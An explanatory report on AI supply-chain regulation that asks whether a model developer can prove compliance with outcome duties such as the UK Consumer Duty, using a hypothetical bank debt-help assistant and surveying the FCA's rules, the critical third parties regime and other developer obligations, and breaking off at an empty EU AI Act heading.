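# Can a model developer show compliance with outcome duties it cannot observe downstream?

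## What is an outcome duty, and why is it hard for a model developer?

An outcome duty is a legal duty under which compliance depends on the results people experience, or on a company's efforts to bring about good results. One example is the UK's Consumer Duty, under which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. When it published a review of AI in retail finance in July 2026, the FCA described its approach to AI as "outcomes focussed" and named the Consumer Duty as one of the regimes it relies on. So a bank that provides an AI model for its customers to use is accountable for how those customers fare.

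The bank often uses a model built by a developer, a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many different products. The developer usually has no contract with the bank's customers and no record of what happens to them. If a law or the bank's purchase contract imposed an outcome duty on the developer too, the developer would have to show something about people it has never dealt with. How hard that is depends a good deal on the kind of duty.

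### Three ways to regulate a company

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they apply to a company's planning, its actions, or the effects of those actions on other people. A technology-based rule applies to actions and prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule applies to effects, fixing a result and leaving the method to the company. A management-based rule applies to planning and requires the company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

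A regulator could order a plant that handles toxic chemicals to fit a particular ventilation system. The regulator could instead cap workers' exposure to a chemical and let the managers decide how to stay under the cap. Or it could require the managers to analyse what might go wrong and write operating procedures, roughly as the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration did in 1992.

Performance-based regulation is also called "outcomes-based" (*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, 2020), and an outcome duty is a duty of this kind. Rules that prescribe actions or require planning create process duties, which a company meets by carrying out set steps, whatever the result. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less but did not require them to follow the plans, so a firm could comply fully and still use as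 much as before. Real rules also mix the types. US meat plants must write a food-safety plan, but a plant that ships contaminated meat can be in breach even if its paperwork is good.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of rule depends on how cheaply the government can measure the effects and how alike the regulated firms are. Performance rules suit effects that are cheap to measure, and prescribed technology suits similar firms with stable technology. The case for management-based rules is strongest where the effects are hard to measure and the firms differ. In a footnote, they count an effect as measurable if someone can calculate it reliably from inputs, as with a power station's carbon dioxide emissions, which can be calculated from the fuel it burns. A developer that cannot observe outcomes cannot calculate them as reliably from tests of its model, because the link between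 a chatbot's reply and a household's finances is less dependable than the chemistry of combustion.

Coglianese (2017) argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such regulation can work poorly, especially when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. His shorter article in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), uses Volkswagen as an example. The carmaker evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, even though the limits were numerical and instruments can detect the pollutant. Coglianese also observes that performance rules differ in who must prove compliance. This could decide the outcome for a developer with little evidence, which would be protected if the regulator had to prove a bad outcome but could not show compliance if it had to prove a good one itself.

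Outcomes are even harder to measure for general-purpose AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the effects that matter can be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted braking systems, which can take the same test as any other brakes. No such test exists for a model that drafts letters in one product and discusses debts in another. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that the uses of a general-purpose model share no common goal that a regulator could write a rule around. They share only technical properties, such as size and computing power, which do not correspond to any particular harm.

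Coglianese and Crum conclude that AI calls for management-based rules, and they find such rules at the core of the EU's AI Act. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) classes almost all AI regulation in the West so far as management-based. Such rules appeal partly because they leave decisions to whoever knows most about the risks, which in a meat plant is the company that runs it. But with a general-purpose model, that knowledge is split between one company that knows the model and another that knows the customers.

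### A duty to succeed and a duty to try

Even a duty that is plainly about results can take two forms. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that works on harmonising private law, distinguishes them in its model rules for contracts. A party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. A courier who promises delivery by Friday has failed if the parcel arrives on Saturday, but a surgeon who operates with proper care has normally fulfilled the contract even if the patient does not recover.

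UNIDROIT lists four factors for deciding which duty a contract contains: the wording, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. These rules are for contracts, and a regulator can ignore them, but the last two factors also fit model developers well. Whether a model's advice ends well for a bank customer depends heavily on choices that the bank and its suppliers make. This is a reason to expect developers to have duties of effort more often than duties of result.

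The two forms of duty require different evidence. Under a duty to achieve a result, the developer needs to know what happened to people. Thorough testing does not help if they came to harm, and without any information about them the developer cannot prove whether it met the duty. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, the evidence is about the developer's own conduct, such as what it tested, whom it warned, what it fixed and how quickly. A developer that does not know the outcomes may still be able to show compliance with this second duty, but it cannot safely use ignorance as an excuse, because a reasonable developer might have looked for the information.

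A duty to take reasonable steps towards a good outcome has no fixed list of steps, unlike a process duty, which it can be mistaken for. The developer therefore has to argue that the steps it chose were adequate for that outcome, and to do that it needs some idea of how the results are turning out.

### Between the developer and the customer

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that help build AI and put it to use. An organisation is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is "downstream". To map the network, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They stress that the map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals. One company can hold several positions in the chain. OpenAI both trains models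 and runs ChatGPT, so it deals directly with ChatGPT's users.

The difficulty starts when other companies come between the developer and the end user. Typically, the developer trains the model, and a cloud platform runs it on its own computers and sells access. An application builder then writes a product around the model, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each user's message. The deployer offers the product to its customers or staff. The end user types the question and is affected by the answer.

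A firm in this chain that buys in a model is responsible for the whole product, but the supplier decides what the model is and when to change it, so the firm has to check a model that may change without its noticing, according to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026). Each organisation can also see only the instructions it has added itself, so it cannot tell whether a biased answer comes from its own prompt, someone else's or a combination of the two, according to *Position is Power* (2025). A witness told a UK Parliament committee that bank managers may have "imperfect sight" into models from third parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that commercial confidentiality is probably the main reason organisations don't share what they know about risks, and adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk.

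Most of this work describes a deployer looking up the chain. A developer looking down it has the same trouble in reverse.

### The debt-help assistant

In a hypothetical case, a UK bank offers customers in arrears a debt-help assistant. A software firm built the assistant on a general-purpose model, which it buys through a cloud platform. A customer in England is behind on her credit card with the bank. She has £180 left this month, and a £180 instalment of council tax, the local tax on homes, is due. She asks the assistant which to pay. It tells her to pay the credit card first because the card charges interest, and she does.

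The advice is wrong, though it sounds sensible. *Priority debts and bills*, a guide from the debt charity StepChange, lists council tax among the debts to pay first and ranks credit cards lower. National Debtline, a free advice service, explains that this is because priority creditors have stronger powers to make people pay. In England, the council sends a reminder that gives her seven days to pay. If she still cannot pay, she loses the right to pay by instalments, and the rest of the year's bill falls due after another seven days. On a bill of £1,800 with two of ten instalments paid, that turns a missed £180 into a debt of £1,440. The council can then ask a magistrates' court for a liability order and send bailiffs, who charge £79 when they take the case and another £247 if they visit to take control of her goods. The government's April 2026 announcement, *Council tax shake-up to protect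 the most vulnerable households*, promises people 63 days before the full bill falls due, starting in the 2027/28 tax year.

On the day she pays the card, the knowledge might lie like this:

| Party | What it is likely to know | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model did in tests; perhaps the volume of use | The reply, the customer, possibly the bank's involvement |
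| Cloud platform | The software firm's account; the text while its computers process it | Whether the reply was good advice |
| Software firm | Its own instructions to the model; the conversation, if it may keep logs | Her other bills and what she paid |
| Bank | Who she is, her card account, probably the conversation | The missed council tax instalment |
| Customer | Her bills and what she paid | That the advice was wrong |

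The bank is closest to her, but its records are the most misleading. They show a customer in arrears who used the assistant and then made a payment, which looks like a success. The council's files record the harm, but the council is not part of the supply chain.

### Output and outcome

A developer faces two separate obstacles to proving an outcome. The first is that it may never see the text the model returned. Whether it does depends on how the customer's message reaches the model and on the contracts along that route. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that the application builder and the company hosting the model both receive usage data, but that users and builders often expect the host to keep it private. If the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to run, the data may be spread over many small hosts.

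The other gap is between the output and the outcome. With the full conversation, the developer could see that the model recommended paying the card, but not whether she took the advice. She might have ignored it, or phoned the council and agreed a repayment plan. The same advice would do no such harm to somebody whose council tax was paid up. Even a correct reply could be followed by a visit from the bailiffs if she didn't have the £180. To say that the reply caused the harm, somebody would need some idea of what she would have done without it.

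Regulators encountered this gap long before chatbots. US rules once required containers for medicines and hazardous household products to pass a test of child resistance. The Regulatory Review recounts that adults also found the containers hard to open, and many left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning that the rule was meant to reduce. Air bags met a standard based on crash dummies the size of an average man, but they endangered children and smaller adults. In both cases, the product passed its test and the harm appeared only once people used it. For the debt-help assistant, the equivalent evidence is a reminder letter from the council, and the developer ordinarily has no way to learn that the customer received one.

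## What must a firm prove under the UK Consumer Duty?

Some financial firms already face a version of the developer's problem. An insurer that sells through brokers may never meet the people it insures, and a fund manager that sells through investment platforms may not know which other firms are reselling its fund. Both have had to comply with the Consumer Duty since July 2023, so the FCA has had to decide what a company must prove about customers it cannot see. Its answer concerns the company's conduct more than the word "outcome" suggests.

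### What the Duty requires

The Duty starts from Principle 12, which requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, the part of its Handbook that contains the Duty's rules, expands on this with three "cross-cutting" rules. A firm must act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

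A firm that satisfies all three cross-cutting rules has satisfied Principle 12, because those rules "exhaust" what the Principle requires. The detailed rules help to define the cross-cutting rules but do not exhaust them, so a firm could follow every detailed rule and still be in breach for conduct that none of them covers.

The FCA calls the four areas "the four outcomes", which is confusing because most of their rules are about what the firm does. A few rules do sound like duties to achieve a result. A manufacturer, the firm that designs a product, must "ensure" that the product provides fair value, and the rule on foreseeable harm has no exception for firms that tried hard. But under another rule, the whole Duty requires only what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm doing the same work with the same product.

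The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) states that Principle 12 does not mean individual customers will always get good outcomes. For instance, a mortgage lender does not breach the Duty by failing to remove the risk of repossession if it reasonably believes the borrower understood and accepted that risk. The FCA looks at what the firm knew, or could reasonably have known, at the time. In UNIDROIT's terms, the Duty is much closer to a duty of best efforts than to a duty to achieve a specific result.

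One wrong answer from the debt-help assistant would therefore not settle whether the bank had breached the Duty. But debt charities publish the order in which to pay bills, so a prudent bank would surely check what the assistant tells people to pay first. A bank that never checked would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The FCA also says that customers are particularly exposed to harm when they fall into arrears, and that a firm may have to do more for them then. Once the bank finds out that its acts or omissions have caused foreseeable harm, it must take appropriate action to put things right, which can include compensation.

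### Evidence about outcomes

Under the FCA's rules, a firm must regularly monitor the outcomes that customers receive. A firm that doesn't do this breaks the rules even if it treats every customer well. The monitoring must be good enough to show whether products meet customers' needs and give fair value, whether customers get the information and support they need, whether some groups do worse than others, and whether the firm's acts or omissions have harmed anyone.

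At least once a year, the board must review and approve a report on customers' outcomes. The board must also confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm complies with the Duty, and agree what to do about any customers who have had, or may get, poor outcomes.

Coglianese pointed out that performance rules differ in who has to prove compliance. Under the Duty, much of the practical burden is on the firm. The FCA tells firms to expect to show, at every stage of their dealings with it, that they focus on good outcomes. It prescribes no format for the evidence and accepts that some monitoring will cover only a sample of customers, chosen according to risk. It suggests sources such as customer files, recorded calls, mystery shopping, focus groups and outside surveys. It regards complaints as useful but insufficient, which makes sense for the debt-help assistant because a customer who doesn't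 know that the advice was wrong has no reason to complain.

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), published on 27 July, describes how firms have handled these requirements. Officials read board reports and firms' answers to information requests, and surveyed 56 firms. They started from the view that collecting data or listing metrics does not by itself show that customers are getting good outcomes. A firm should be able to explain what it learned from its information, what it did in response, and whether that helped.

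Two sellers of high-risk products identified who was at risk and then changed what they did. One studied the applicants it had turned down and found that some of its marketing channels were sending it large numbers of people without enough income or savings for its products. It ended two paid affiliate relationships as a result. The other compared customers' net deposits with their declared income and looked individually at everyone above a threshold. It closed the accounts of people who were borrowing to trade and checked on the welfare of some who made frequent deposits.

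The weaker firms often had plenty of data, but some used conversion rates or the share of reviews completed as a stand-in for customer outcomes without defining a good outcome. One set thresholds for complaints, client retention and other measures but could not consistently explain what it had based them on. Another found that its live chat was confusing and slow and agreed remedies that included staff training, but later evidence showed that it was still passing customers from one agent to another. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow points to a similar weakness in the review's findings on governance, where firms had often documented their arrangements better than they could demonstrate them in practice. Boards often read the reports without challenging them.

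One of the FCA's good examples should be treated with caution because it measures speed. A firm added a chat function to its app and later used AI to route customers to the right team. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours. Speed was a reasonable measure there because customers had asked for a more direct way to raise queries. It would be of very little use in assessing the debt-help assistant, which gave its wrong answer within seconds.

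The bank would do better to begin by defining a good outcome for customers who use the assistant. For example, a customer who asks which bill to pay first might learn which debts have the most serious consequences. Staff could check a sample of conversations against that definition and phone some of the customers a month later. If the bank also held their current accounts, it could look for council tax payments that had stopped. It may need to clean up its payment data first. One firm in the FCA's review found tax payments to HMRC in the wrong category and gambling payments that its system did not identify consistently. After correcting the rules, it improved the accuracy of its categories by 12.8%.

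The share of customers in arrears who make a card payment after using the assistant is an unreliable measure, because it would rise if the assistant gave its wrong advice more often.

### Firms that never meet the customer

The discussion so far assumes that a firm has some access to its customers, but a firm can owe the Duty without any. The Duty applies if the firm can determine or "materially influence" what happens to them, and a firm whose role leaves it unable to do so may have no obligation under Principle 12. The FCA judges this by the discretion a firm exercises in practice, for example over a product's design, price or distribution, rather than by what its contracts say. It gives three examples of roles too limited to have a material influence: working within a mandate that another firm has set, supplying factual information to another firm, and "Providing IT systems".

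A manufacturer plainly has material influence. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer has to identify its target market, the group of customers whose needs the product should meet. It must then assess the risks to those people, including the vulnerable among them, design and test the product with them in mind, and choose ways of selling it that will reach them. After launch it must regularly review whether the product is reaching the right people. (Insurers and many investment firms follow separate product rules on similar lines. The FCA strengthened the insurance ones in 2021.)

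The target market has to be specific enough to be useful. A firm offering an investment fund might begin with everyone who wants a certain return at a certain risk, then exclude people who cannot keep their money invested for five years. Financial Institutions News (2026) reports that some firms in another FCA review, published in July, had defined a "negative target market" of customers a product would be wrong for, while others gave simplistic and generic descriptions. According to Health & Protection, a trade publication, the same review found that many firms gave limited reasons for their choice of sales channels.

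The manufacturer must give each distributor, the firm that sells the product, enough information to understand the product and who it is for. The distributor must supply relevant information on request, including sales data where appropriate. If the distributor finds a problem when reviewing its own arrangements, it must promptly tell the other firms in the chain what it has done to address the problem. If a manufacturer discovers it has harmed people it cannot contact directly, it must take all reasonable steps to notify them. The FCA suggests asking the distributor to pass on the message.

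The FCA accepts that some manufacturers know nothing about their end customers, and it expects them to do what is reasonable. They could send distributors a periodic survey, ask the next firm in the chain who else is involved, or use what they learn from any direct sales. If another firm won't help, they should work with whatever information they have. A manufacturer that has no information and no way to get it "may not need to take any further action".

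Under the Consumer Duty, a manufacturer that cannot observe outcomes can still comply if it made reasonable efforts to find out about them and used what it found. In that case, it must prove that it made those efforts. This is a large concession for an outcome duty, and it answers much of this report's question for financial firms.

A firm is also responsible only for its own activities and need not oversee the rest of the distribution chain, unless a contract or another rule requires it to. For example, a lender that offers loans through a furniture shop does not have to make sure that the shop follows the Duty. But if the lender learns that the loans are going to the wrong people, it must act, perhaps by changing how it distributes them. Under the current rules, a firm must also tell the FCA if it learns that another firm in the chain may not be complying.

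Firms found these boundaries hard to apply, particularly when several had designed a product together. The FCA issued a statement on joint manufacture in December 2025 and built on it in a consultation, *Consumer Duty* (2026), which ran from June to September. The FCA expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027.

The proposals would divide manufacturers into principal and secondary manufacturers. A principal manufacturer has substantive control over the product's design or operation and would keep the full set of duties. A secondary manufacturer contributes without that control. It would have to consider how its contribution affects the product, its price and its value, and make sure the contribution does not create material risks, such as foreseeable harm to customers.

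Firms that supply only a component could fall outside the Duty altogether. If a firm supplies certain instruments on general commercial terms and does not tailor them to the retail product, the FCA would treat its connection with the customer as too remote. By contrast, in one of the FCA's examples, a firm that designs a financial option to order for another firm's retail investment product is a secondary manufacturer. Similarly, a fund manager whose fund another firm picks for a ready-made portfolio has duties for the fund, but not for the portfolio as a whole if it had no say in the portfolio.

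The FCA also proposes to let a firm rely on what others in the chain tell it, unless it would be unreasonable to do so. A firm could not ignore information that clearly indicated harm. Firms would monitor mainly for themes and trends across the target market, using useful information they can reasonably get, and would spend less effort on established products with well-understood risks than on new ones. As the law firm Linklaters reads the proposals, a manufacturer that finds a material risk of harm through monitoring would have to identify the root cause and remedy whatever is within its control.

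The consultation's proposals would reduce the burden on firms far from the customer, as intended. But the FCA declined to put the whole responsibility on distributors. It had heard that passing information along the chain was one of the hardest parts of the Duty, and it did not think that making distributors answer for every firm would solve that problem.

### A firm that buys in an AI model

In the debt-help example, the bank decides what the assistant is for and which customers can use it. The bank is therefore the service's manufacturer as well as its provider, even though another company wrote the software and a third trained the model. Under FCA guidance that predates ChatGPT, a firm that uses a third party's tool to meet its obligations remains responsible for those obligations, and should use the tool only if it is satisfied that the outputs are appropriate and fit for purpose. A firm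 that outsources work also needs arrangements with its suppliers to capture any data it needs to monitor outcomes.

The bank therefore needs its own grounds for believing that the assistant's answers are fit for people in debt, and it cannot answer the FCA by saying that the model came from another company. It also needs a contract that gives it access to the conversations or other usable evidence. Because the assistant in the example reaches the bank through a software firm and a cloud platform, the bank may have to negotiate for that evidence with companies that have no duty to its customers.

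TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, told the FCA that its members wanted targeted clarification of how the Duty applies when the supply chain includes unregulated technology providers. It made the request in a submission to the Mills Review, an inquiry into AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned from Sheldon Mills. The law firm A&O Shearman, summarising the outcome in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, said that the Duty would stay unchanged but that it expected clarification for autonomous AI. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October and updated it on 1 December. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can try out AI systems. For a bank that buys a model, the underlying obligations are still those in the Handbook and the 2022 guidance.

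In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Respondents wanted to know how to interpret the framework and did not ask for a new one. Mills also found that AI creates or amplifies risks around outcome testing and accountability, especially where models change quickly and decisions rely on complex supply chains.

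Mills describes five roles for the human as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts together with it. A consultant, in Mills's usage, receives recommendations from the AI and makes the decision. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared. An observer lets the AI act continuously within agreed limits and watches the results. Mills argues that accountability becomes harder to trace as the human moves from operator towards observer, particularly where models change over time and firms depend more on model providers and outside AI agents.

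The debt-help assistant only recommends, and the customer decides. If a later version could pay her bills within limits she had set, the bank would no longer have to guess whether she took the advice, because its own records would show the payment. But she might not look at each decision, so she would be less likely to notice a mistake and complain. The bank would also find it harder to work out what had caused a run of bad results if its assistant dealt with another company's agent, or if the developer updated the model halfway through the year.

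Mills also expects that AI may become the main way leading firms evidence outcomes. In an early case from the FCA's monitoring review, a firm used an AI tool to find passages in its communications that might confuse customers. The results largely matched those of earlier tests on people, but the comparison covered only a handful of communications. A bank that used one AI model to judge another's debt advice would need a much larger comparison, and would have to check that the two models did not both put the card first.

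### Would the manufacturer rules work for a model developer?

The Duty applies only to firms and activities within the FCA's regulatory perimeter, and the next section discusses whether a developer could fall within it. But the manufacturer rules already cover companies that have no contact with the end customer, so a legislator who wanted an outcome duty for developers might well start from them, and some would transfer easily.

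| Manufacturer rule | Applied to the developer of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Test the product before sale and stop selling it if it fails | The testing transfers. The penalty for failure is too blunt |
| Approve significant changes before release | Transfers well |
| Give distributors the information they need | Transfers well |
| Act on problems and, where appropriate, tell others in the chain | Transfers well |
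| Make reasonable efforts to learn about outcomes | Transfers, but many deployers would have no duty to answer |
| Specify a target market and design for it | Fails for a model on general sale |
| Choose sales channels that suit the target market | Fails for the same reason |
| Ensure fair value for the retail customer | Fails: the developer may not know what the customer pays or gets |

The rule on product changes may be the most useful one for model developers to borrow. Firms that buy in models have trouble checking them because the supplier can alter them without the firms noticing. Under the Duty, a manufacturer must put any significant adaptation of a product through its approval process before selling it, and the FCA warns that several small changes may together amount to a significant one. A developer could follow a similar rule by testing each new version against the old one and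 telling its business customers what had changed, which it could do without knowing anything about the bank's customers.

The analogy with a model developer fails at the target market, which several other rules depend on. All six requirements in the FCA's rule on approving a product refer to the target market, including assessing the risks to it, designing for its needs and getting the product to it. A developer cannot name software companies as its target market, because the FCA defines the term as the product's end users, not other firms in the chain. The same model might help a pensioner with a credit card bill and a student with an essay. The developer can't assess the risks to its customers when it doesn't know which of these people it is serving, or in what product.

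The FCA allows wide target markets for simple, mass-market products, such as a payment service with free transactions. It wants more detail for complex products, and for products that serve several purposes it wants the target market to cover all the relevant groups. A general-purpose model is both mass-market and complex. Defining its target market as "everyone" might describe its users accurately, but it would not help the developer decide what to test.

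Treating everyone as the target market would also make the rule on failed tests unworkable. If testing shows that an existing product does not meet the needs of the target market, including any vulnerable group within it, the manufacturer must stop selling it immediately and can resume only after fixing it. This rule is sensible for a loan, but it could force the developer of a general-purpose model to withdraw the model from every product in every industry because it gave poor advice to people in arrears.

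A negative target market looks more promising. The developer could list the uses for which the model is unsuitable, or suitable only with extra safeguards, and debt advice might be among them. The list would be useful to deployers and give the developer a claim specific enough to test, but the developer would still have no definition of a good outcome for uses not on the list.

The analogy is stronger when the developer tailors the model. If it adapted a version for the bank's assistant, it would know that the users were UK bank customers in arrears, and it could test whether the model prioritised council tax over credit card debt. It would then resemble the firm that designs an option to order, and the limited duties the FCA proposes for secondary manufacturers would suit it quite well. A developer that sells the same model to everyone on standard terms is more like the supplier of an untailored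 component, which the FCA proposes to leave outside the Duty. That exclusion covers certain financial products and services, and the FCA did not write it with AI models in mind.

The comparison with components is imperfect because an option pays out according to a formula that the buyer can check, while a general-purpose model writes the words the customer reads. When nobody has told the model how to rank her debts, its ranking depends largely on how the developer trained it. The developer therefore has more influence over the customer than the phrase "providing IT systems" suggests, even if it never thought about this bank.

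A legislator would also have to be careful with the concession for manufacturers that cannot see their customers, which applies only if the firm is unable to find the information. A fund manager that sells through platforms may have little say in what the platforms record or pass on. A developer usually writes the terms on which other companies use its model, so it has some choice over what it can see. It may have good reasons to limit this, since business customers often want their data kept private. But if the law excused any developer that lacked information, whatever the reason, the easiest way to comply would be to agree to terms that gave the developer no information.

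## Which legal duties bind the developer itself?

The Consumer Duty makes the bank responsible for its debt-help assistant, but the developer of the underlying model has legal duties of its own. Most of them are process duties, which require documents, tests and incident reports. Other laws require few steps in advance but create liability after harm, so a court can make the developer pay once it has injured or misled somebody. The table shows the main examples as of early December 2026.

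| Where | Law | What it requires of a developer | Kind | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Consumer Duty | Nothing, unless the developer itself carries on a regulated financial activity | Outcome, judged by effort | July 2023 |
| UK | Critical third parties regime | Keep important services to finance running, if the Treasury designates the supplier | Process | January 2025 |
| EU | AI Act, Article 53 | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | Process | August 2025 |
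| EU | AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents | Process, with some duty of effort | August 2025 |
| EU | Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by a defective product or component | Liability after harm | 9 December 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | Process | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reporting | Process | January 2027 |
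| Illinois | SB 315 | Much the same, plus independent audits from 2028 | Process | January 2027 |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Give deployers information about systems that help make important decisions | Process | January 2027 |
| US states | Consumer protection law | Do not deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Liability after harm | Long established |

### The edge of the FCA's authority

The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need the FCA's authorisation from those that do not. Mills explains that a company is inside the perimeter if it carries on a specified activity, for a specified product or investment, continuously and for commercial purposes. The same test applies whether the company uses a call centre or a language model.

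A developer that supplies a model to a bank does not normally carry on any of those activities. It sells access to software, and the bank gives the advice. The Consumer Duty therefore does not bind the developer, and no general AI law does either. Mills noted in July 2026 that the UK had no dedicated AI regulator and no AI regime covering all sectors.

Many developers also offer a chatbot directly to the public. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, discussed these products in a speech on 19 October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably come within it. So if the customer in arrears had asked a general-purpose chatbot instead, she might have received the same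 wrong answer without any of the protection she has as the bank's customer.

EconoTimes reports that in an April survey for the FCA, only 40% of 5,026 users of retail financial services knew that someone who took investment advice from a general-purpose tool would have no official way to seek redress. Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline. A developer could easily show that it had added a disclaimer, though that would be poor evidence that anyone had made a better decision.

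On 24 November, the FCA published its expectations for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Once a company's agent begins to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, the company must work out which activities need authorisation, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). Calling the business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it.

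*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists activities that may need authorisation, including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. Some products may need it at launch, and others may come within the rules later as they change. The FCA intends to keep assessing these services as they develop. Developers often add features to products already on sale, so a chatbot that only explains bills at launch might later need authorisation because it can also pay them.

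The FCA also acknowledged that the legal questions are harder when a language model relies on personalised context. Mills describes the existing rules as treating a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances as regulated advice, while guidance usually provides information or narrows the options. A chatbot that stores details of a user's income, debts and earlier questions can go from giving guidance to giving something very like advice without anyone at the developer deciding that it should.

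A developer that obtained authorisation and offered such an agent to retail customers would generally owe them the Consumer Duty. Much like the bank, it would then have to monitor outcomes, and its own payment records would help. Those records would not cover customers who used its model through somebody else's app.

Other UK regulators have taken a similar line. On 30 October, the FCA and its fellow members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the competition, data protection and communications regulators, issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Its point, as Loosemore (2026) summarises it in the blog post *Latest Agentic Score*, is that the law still applies to agents, not least to the companies that offer them to consumers. On 16 November, the regulators sent ministers a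 joint letter, which the DRCF (2026) describes as setting out their expectations of firms bringing these agents to market. Loosemore quotes their complaint in the letter that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". Neither document can create a new legal duty, but a developer that ignored them would find it harder to claim that it had not known the rules applied.

Mills thought the perimeter might need to change because general-purpose tools increasingly influence financial decisions from outside it. He recommended that the FCA review the tools' scale and impact within three to six months of his July report, so by early January 2027. The review would cover how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debts, and whether the legal tests suit a continuous conversation. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or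 change nothing. Mills only recommended the review, although A&O Shearman wrote that the FCA "will" carry it out. In her October speech, Rusu said the FCA was working six of his seven recommendations into its existing activities.

Mills also suggested new powers in the longer term. Some would come from the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under regulation without requiring full authorisation. Others would let the FCA and other sector regulators directly enforce parts of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, under which the competition regulator already has powers. He also wanted the government to strengthen the FCA's powers over critical third parties.

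The Designated Activities Regime seems the most likely way to impose an outcome duty on developers. The Treasury could designate, for example, personalised debt guidance from general-purpose chatbots, and the FCA could write rules for it. But the duty would most naturally fall on whoever ran the chatbot. To impose it on the developer of a model used in a bank's assistant, the government would have to regulate the supply of the model itself.

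### Critical third parties

UK financial firms use third-party AI in 53% of their high-materiality systems, according to a Bank of England and FCA survey reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The critical third parties regime addresses one risk of this dependence, that a single supplier's failure could disrupt many firms at once.

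The Treasury decides which suppliers the regime covers, using a power in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) explains. It usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators but does not need one, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The Treasury considers whether disruption to the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

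In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

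As of 17 November, the Treasury had designated nine companies as critical third parties, and none was a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The first four, in July, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The other five were BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the regulators oversee only the systemic services that a designated company provides to finance. The Treasury expects the total to remain small.

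A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that the regulators can require the supplier to test how it would cope with disruption, report incidents in stages, assess its own compliance and submit to reviews by outside experts. A supplier can do these things and prove it without knowing how any bank customer fared.

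Designation would therefore do little for the customer in arrears. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), designation is different from authorisation, and oversight extends only to the resilience of the supplier's services. Resilience mostly means keeping a service running, and the assistant was running normally when it told her to pay the credit card. Mills's concern about shared models is wider. If an update makes a widely used model worse, all the firms using it could start giving poor answers on the same day. He wanted stronger powers partly because the present regime covers only systemic issues.

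### The EU's AI Act

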